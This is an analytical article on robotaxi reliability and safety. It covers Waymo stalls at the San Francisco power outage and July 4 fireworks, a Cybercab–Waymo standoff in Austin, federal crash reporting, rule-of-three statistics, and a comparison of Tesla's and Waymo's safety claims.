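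Waymo temporarily shut down its entire San Francisco fleet, according to *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (The Star, 2025). In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). He also questioned whether remote operators in the Philippines could judge conditions on the ground in an emergency.

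Suspending the service keeps more cars from joining the jam, but it doesn't clear those already blocking a junction. If Tesla had suspended its service after the Grand Prix, spectators relying on a Cybercab would also have had to find another way home at the same time as everybody else.

### The Fourth of July fireworks

The fireworks in San Francisco are the closest comparison to the Grand Prix, because a large crowd left one place at about the same time. More than 100,000 people came to the city for the celebrations. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed, and traffic in the Presidio had few ways out. Dozens of Waymos got stuck there, and some had to be towed. The exact number is not public, but one witness, Jermaine Ellis, saw about 20. A long line of them blocked Edie Road, a key connecting road.

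Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie largely blamed Waymo and gaps in state oversight, and wrote to California's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars had "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians". KQED reported that his letter also described city shuttle buses trapped in the gridlock. The controls that let emergency workers move a car reportedly failed too, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). This failure matters for Austin because Tesla's emergency plan also relies on police and firefighters getting control of the car.

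It is hard to say how much of the jam was Waymo's fault. More people came than the city expected, many by car, and the transit agency apologised for its own failures. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things", even though he wanted the state to consider banning them during major events. The congestion probably stopped the first Waymos, which then made it worse.

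Waymo answered the criticism by listing events it had "successfully supported", including World Cup matches, the 2026 Super Bowl and the NBA's All-Star Weekend. The statement, quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), gives no waiting times or failure counts for any of them. If those events went as well as Waymo says, a company with far more experience than Tesla handled several large crowds and still had dozens of cars stuck at the next one, probably because that crowd left at night by a few narrow roads, with poor phone service. One good Grand Prix therefore can't establish that Tesla's service copes with crowds in general. Most of the Austin crowd left in daylight, from a venue that was built for big events and had newly widened roads.

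Waymo promised to apply what it had learned, but Lurie wanted the company to "prove it before you deploy it" by showing that it could keep people moving and respond to breakdowns as they happened. In his letter, he came closer to describing a real stress test than anyone writing about the Grand Prix, although he didn't say how many stalled cars would count as a failure. Kevin Mullin, who represents part of the Bay Area in Congress, has proposed a bill on how driverless cars handle power cuts and unusual traffic, according to KQED.

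By October, San Francisco had a more cautious plan. Transit officials mapped areas where Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers during Fleet Week. The map covered the waterfront north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, along with much of the Embarcadero (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Officials said they based the limits on "lessons learned" from 4 July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. The city has little legal power over driverless cars, so the plan presumably depended on Waymo or the state cooperating. In November, Waymo also paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of a storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

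Tesla opened the track to its cars just before the Grand Prix instead of keeping them a few streets away. That was a bolder test of the cars, and more useful to spectators if it worked. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from big events could be only a short-term answer. Hospital staff and night cleaners still need to travel during a festival.

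### A standoff in Austin

Nine days after the race, a much smaller incident in Austin showed how robotaxis can block one another. On Tuesday 3 November, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted a photograph of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. He said the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane while another Waymo came up behind him. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) also describes a second picture, taken from the street, that shows the Cybercab boxed in while its screen still read "Arriving soon".

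On Dowling's account, the Cybercab did nothing wrong. It could not drive forward or reverse, so one of the Waymos had to move first. A human driver in the wrong lane would probably have backed up, and the driver at the rear would have made room. But Tesla's remote staff could move only the Cybercab, and Waymo's could move only the two Waymos. Alvarez doesn't say how long the standoff lasted or who ended it, so it may have been over in a minute.

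A standoff can also happen between cars from the same company. ABC7 had earlier reported one between three Waymos in San Francisco. Computer scientists call the general problem a deadlock, in which each car waits for another to move and none does. Engineers can program cars to back away after a set time, but that works only if there is space behind them. There may be none in a queue outside a racetrack, where one car facing the wrong way at the front could hold up every taxi in the line.

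## What one weekend can show about safety

None of the accounts of the race weekend mentions a crash, an injury or a traffic citation involving a Tesla robotaxi. But minor crashes rarely make the news, and the federal crash reports for 23 to 25 October were not due until mid-December. A citation would be even harder to find, because it would be in police or court records, not in the federal crash data.

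### How crashes become public

A standing federal order requires companies to report crashes involving their automated driving systems to NHTSA. According to Waymo, companies must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death.

These reports come out in monthly batches. The batch Electrek examined in mid-March covered mid-January to mid-February, so crashes took one to two months to appear. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) dates the November batch to the 16th. If that batch follows the same pattern, it ends around 15 October, eight days before Formula 1 practice began, and the next batch will include any crashes from the race weekend.

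Even then, Tesla may later revise a crash report. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes a July 2025 crash that Tesla first reported as causing only property damage. In December, Tesla filed another report adding that the crash had caused minor injuries and a hospitalisation.

Tesla also used to withhold the narrative, the part of the form describing what happened, as "confidential business information". Waymo and Zoox often gave more detail, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes*. One of Tesla's entries from last winter recorded little more than a car going straight ahead and hitting a fixed object at 17 mph. The narratives seem to have become public around May 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, from the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, welcomed the change but left open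 whether Tesla had made it voluntarily.

The narratives can include facts missing from the rest of the form. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found five crashes in which a remote employee had been driving the car. In two of them, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver field, so only the narrative showed that the car was being driven remotely.

### The rule of three

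If the December batch contains no Tesla robotaxi crash in Austin on those three days, how much that shows about safety will depend on how far the cars drove. By Tesla's own figures, its Austin fleet drove 438,000 driverless miles in the week before the race weekend. At that rate, it would have driven about 188,000 miles over the three days. The real distance may well have been greater, since the fleet was growing and weekends are busy.

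If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its crash rate at about 3/n per mile. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would have at least one crash in that distance more than 95% of the time, so a clean record rules out such rates at 95% confidence.

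highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ miles without a crash

For 188,000 miles, the limit is one crash per 63,000 miles. TechSpot puts the national average for human drivers at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 with an allowance for unreported crashes. So a fleet that crashed three times as often as the average American driver could, with some luck, still finish the weekend without a crash.

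However, the national average understates how often human drivers crash on city streets, because it includes highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the Austin streets it serves is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 308,000 miles. That rate is higher than TechSpot's figure for all police-reported crashes, even though most of those injure nobody.

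About 72% of police-reported crashes nationally involve only property damage, according to Tesla, and NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Applying these proportions to Waymo's benchmark gives a rough estimate of about 17 crashes of all kinds per million miles on those streets, or one per 58,000 miles. The true figure could easily be quite different, because national proportions may not fit Austin, but this estimate is probably a fairer comparison for a fleet that has to report even minor crashes.

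The table below applies the rule to several kinds of crash. The last column shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a crash of that kind to show that it has them less often than human drivers do.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers have one every | Chance of none in 188,000 miles at the human rate | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, Austin streets (rough estimate) | 58,000 miles | 4% | 174,000 |
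| Any, national average | 200,000 | 39% | 600,000 |
| Police-reported, national average | 500,000 | 69% | 1.5 million |
| With any injury, Austin streets | 308,000 | 54% | 920,000 |
| With an airbag deployed, Austin streets | 431,000 | 65% | 1.3 million |
| With a serious injury, Austin streets | 5.9 million | 97% | 17.6 million |

If the Austin estimate is about right, a weekend without even a scrape would be mildly good news for Tesla. Avoiding only serious crashes would mean very little, because ordinary drivers would do the same 97% of the time over that distance. At 438,000 miles a week, Tesla would need about 40 weeks without a serious injury in Austin to show that its cars do better than human drivers. Even the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December, according to Kothari, would be too few.

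### The driverless crashes before the race

Tesla's record suggests that the December batch will probably include at least one crash. Motorhead, the newsletter of the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles up to the end of September, or roughly one per 83,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 188,000 miles would average 2.3 crashes, with only about a 10% chance of none.

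Most of these crashes would get little news coverage on their own. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved Cybercabs with steering wheels and human supervisors, in Austin and three other places. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, another rolled off a kerb at 3 mph after crossing the pavement, and a third was hit by another vehicle in a parking lot. The most violent crash was a collision with a passenger car at 53 mph in Florida. Tesla reported its effect on the people involved as "unknown".

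Accounts differ on whether a driverless Cybercab has hurt anybody. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that both injury crashes happened at higher speeds with a test driver on board, and that none of the driverless cars was going faster than about 8 km/h (5 mph). Motorhead, which also counts Model Ys, lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital.

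On the figures below, the fleet's crash rate per mile fell after July, although Motorhead argues that the service is getting less safe because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Mileage was also rising fast. In July, Tesla's AI chief boasted of more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By then the fleet had had between six and nine crashes on Motorhead's count, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles, so his claim holds only if none of them counts as notable. From then until the end of September, the fleet had 15 to 18 crashes in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 90,000 to 107,000.

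The cars with safety monitors did no better. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles from the first 14 crashes, up to January 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* compared this with human drivers' one minor collision per 229,000 miles and concluded that the robotaxis had incidents four times as often. Tesla did not immediately respond when CBS News asked about the same 14 crashes.

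The "four times" figure is probably unfair to Tesla. The 14 crashes include one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few human drivers would report, and another in which a car was standing still when it and a bus collided. One crash per 57,000 miles would be about the same as the rough estimate for human drivers on Austin streets, though that would still be disappointing for a car with a trained employee watching over it.

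The five remote-driving crashes have drawn a different criticism. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, pointed out that every remote takeover in the federal data ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after crashes, so a takeover that went well would not appear. The five crashes could have come from ten takeovers or ten thousand, so the data can't show how often remote takeovers end in a crash.

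Motorhead notes, more persuasively, that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control, and that more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 contain no case of a remote operator driving. Tesla evidently relies on remote driving in some situations that its software can't handle, and a closed lane outside a racetrack could easily be one of them.

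### Tesla's first safety report

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October, the day before practice began. It covers driving from 22 January, when the first cars ran without monitors, to 18 October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), another machine-written brief, gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California. California is odd here because, according to Motorhead, Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides there. The brief may be wrong, or the total may include some supervised driving.

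IT之家 reported that Dallas accounted for 608,130 miles without a monitor, second only to Austin. Austin's cars drove about 775,000 miles in the last two weeks of the period alone, so the city's total is at least that and at most about 2.5 million, which is the overall total minus Dallas's miles. If Motorhead's figure of nearly two million miles to the end of September is right, more than a third of the overall distance was driven in the first 18 days of October, and the report covers a service that had only just become large.

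Tesla claims no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over those 3.1 million miles. It estimates from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. DoNews doesn't give a total for minor crashes or define "injury".

The claim of no injuries is hard to reconcile with the driverless crash that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have counted only its own passengers, or only crashes it considered the car's fault. The brief may also have left out a qualification. The federal reports are the more reliable source, because Tesla must file them by law and others can check them against police records.

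Tesla's cars probably injured fewer people over 3.1 million miles than human drivers would have, even with the hospital case included, provided that nobody later adds injuries to the other crash reports. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is a little stricter than Waymo's figures for Austin, which would predict about ten injury crashes and seven with an airbag over that distance. If human drivers would average nine injury crashes, they would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none and about a 1 in 800 chance of having no more than one. The distance is too short to support any conclusion about serious injuries, because human drivers would average only about half of one such crash at Waymo's benchmark for Austin.

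Tesla uses a different benchmark for the supervised software it sells to private owners. To calculate it, Tesla takes a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed and divides by all the miles driven in the country. It then splits the result between highways and other roads using the record of manually driven Teslas. Tesla concedes that this involves unavoidable assumptions, including about unreported crashes, but says the safety benefit is "clear and undeniable". The record of supervised cars doesn't show how safe the Robotaxi is, because an attentive owner can prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

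### Waymo's record

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost 90 times the distance in Tesla's report. By its own data, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

Waymo had driven about 21 million miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14 such crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.17. So Waymo's Austin record is only now long enough to show that its cars cause fewer serious injuries there than people do, and Tesla's record is much shorter.

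Waymo starts from the reports it has to file with NHTSA and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, since police data don't count such vehicles either. It requests the police report for serious injuries and classes a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

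Each of these choices is reasonable, but Waymo made them itself, and the benchmark comes from papers by its own researchers. Waymo responds that it publishes the number of each federal report it used, so that anyone can repeat the analysis. It also says there is no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison between driverless cars and people. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo's openness and hoped other companies would follow, although his comments appear on Waymo's own website.

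The best independent criticism of Waymo is about what these figures leave out. Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco during the power cut and after the fireworks held up buses and fire trucks, but a stall doesn't count as a crash if the car hits nothing. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, Waymo's comparison won't include the resulting harm.

### Comparing the two companies

Tesla's zero injuries and Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles probably don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show that Tesla is safer. Waymo counts any crash in which anyone reported even a minor injury, whoever caused it. Tesla's definition is unclear, and its count conflicts with the federal data.

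If Tesla had one injury crash in 3.1 million miles, its rate would be 0.32 per million miles. But a single crash is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8 per million. Waymo's rate is well inside that range, so Tesla's cars could be much safer than Waymo's or more than twice as dangerous.

The companies also drove in different places and at different hours. Most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, while Tesla's were mostly in Texas. For most of the period, Tesla's cars stopped running in the late evening, so they missed many of the hours when streets are dark and other drivers are more likely to be drunk or tired. A fair comparison would cover the same streets, hours and months, and apply one definition of an injury to both companies' federal reports. Austin is the obvious place for it, but Waymo publishes its mileage with a delay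 of several months.

Neither company's crash record shows how often a car drives badly without hitting anything. The federal petition about robotaxis speeding past schools lists no crashes or injuries, as NHTSA noted when it opened the file. The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described a Cybercab ride in Texas in which the car ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there and drove past his destination looking for somewhere to stop. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* gives no date for the ride and mentions no citation.
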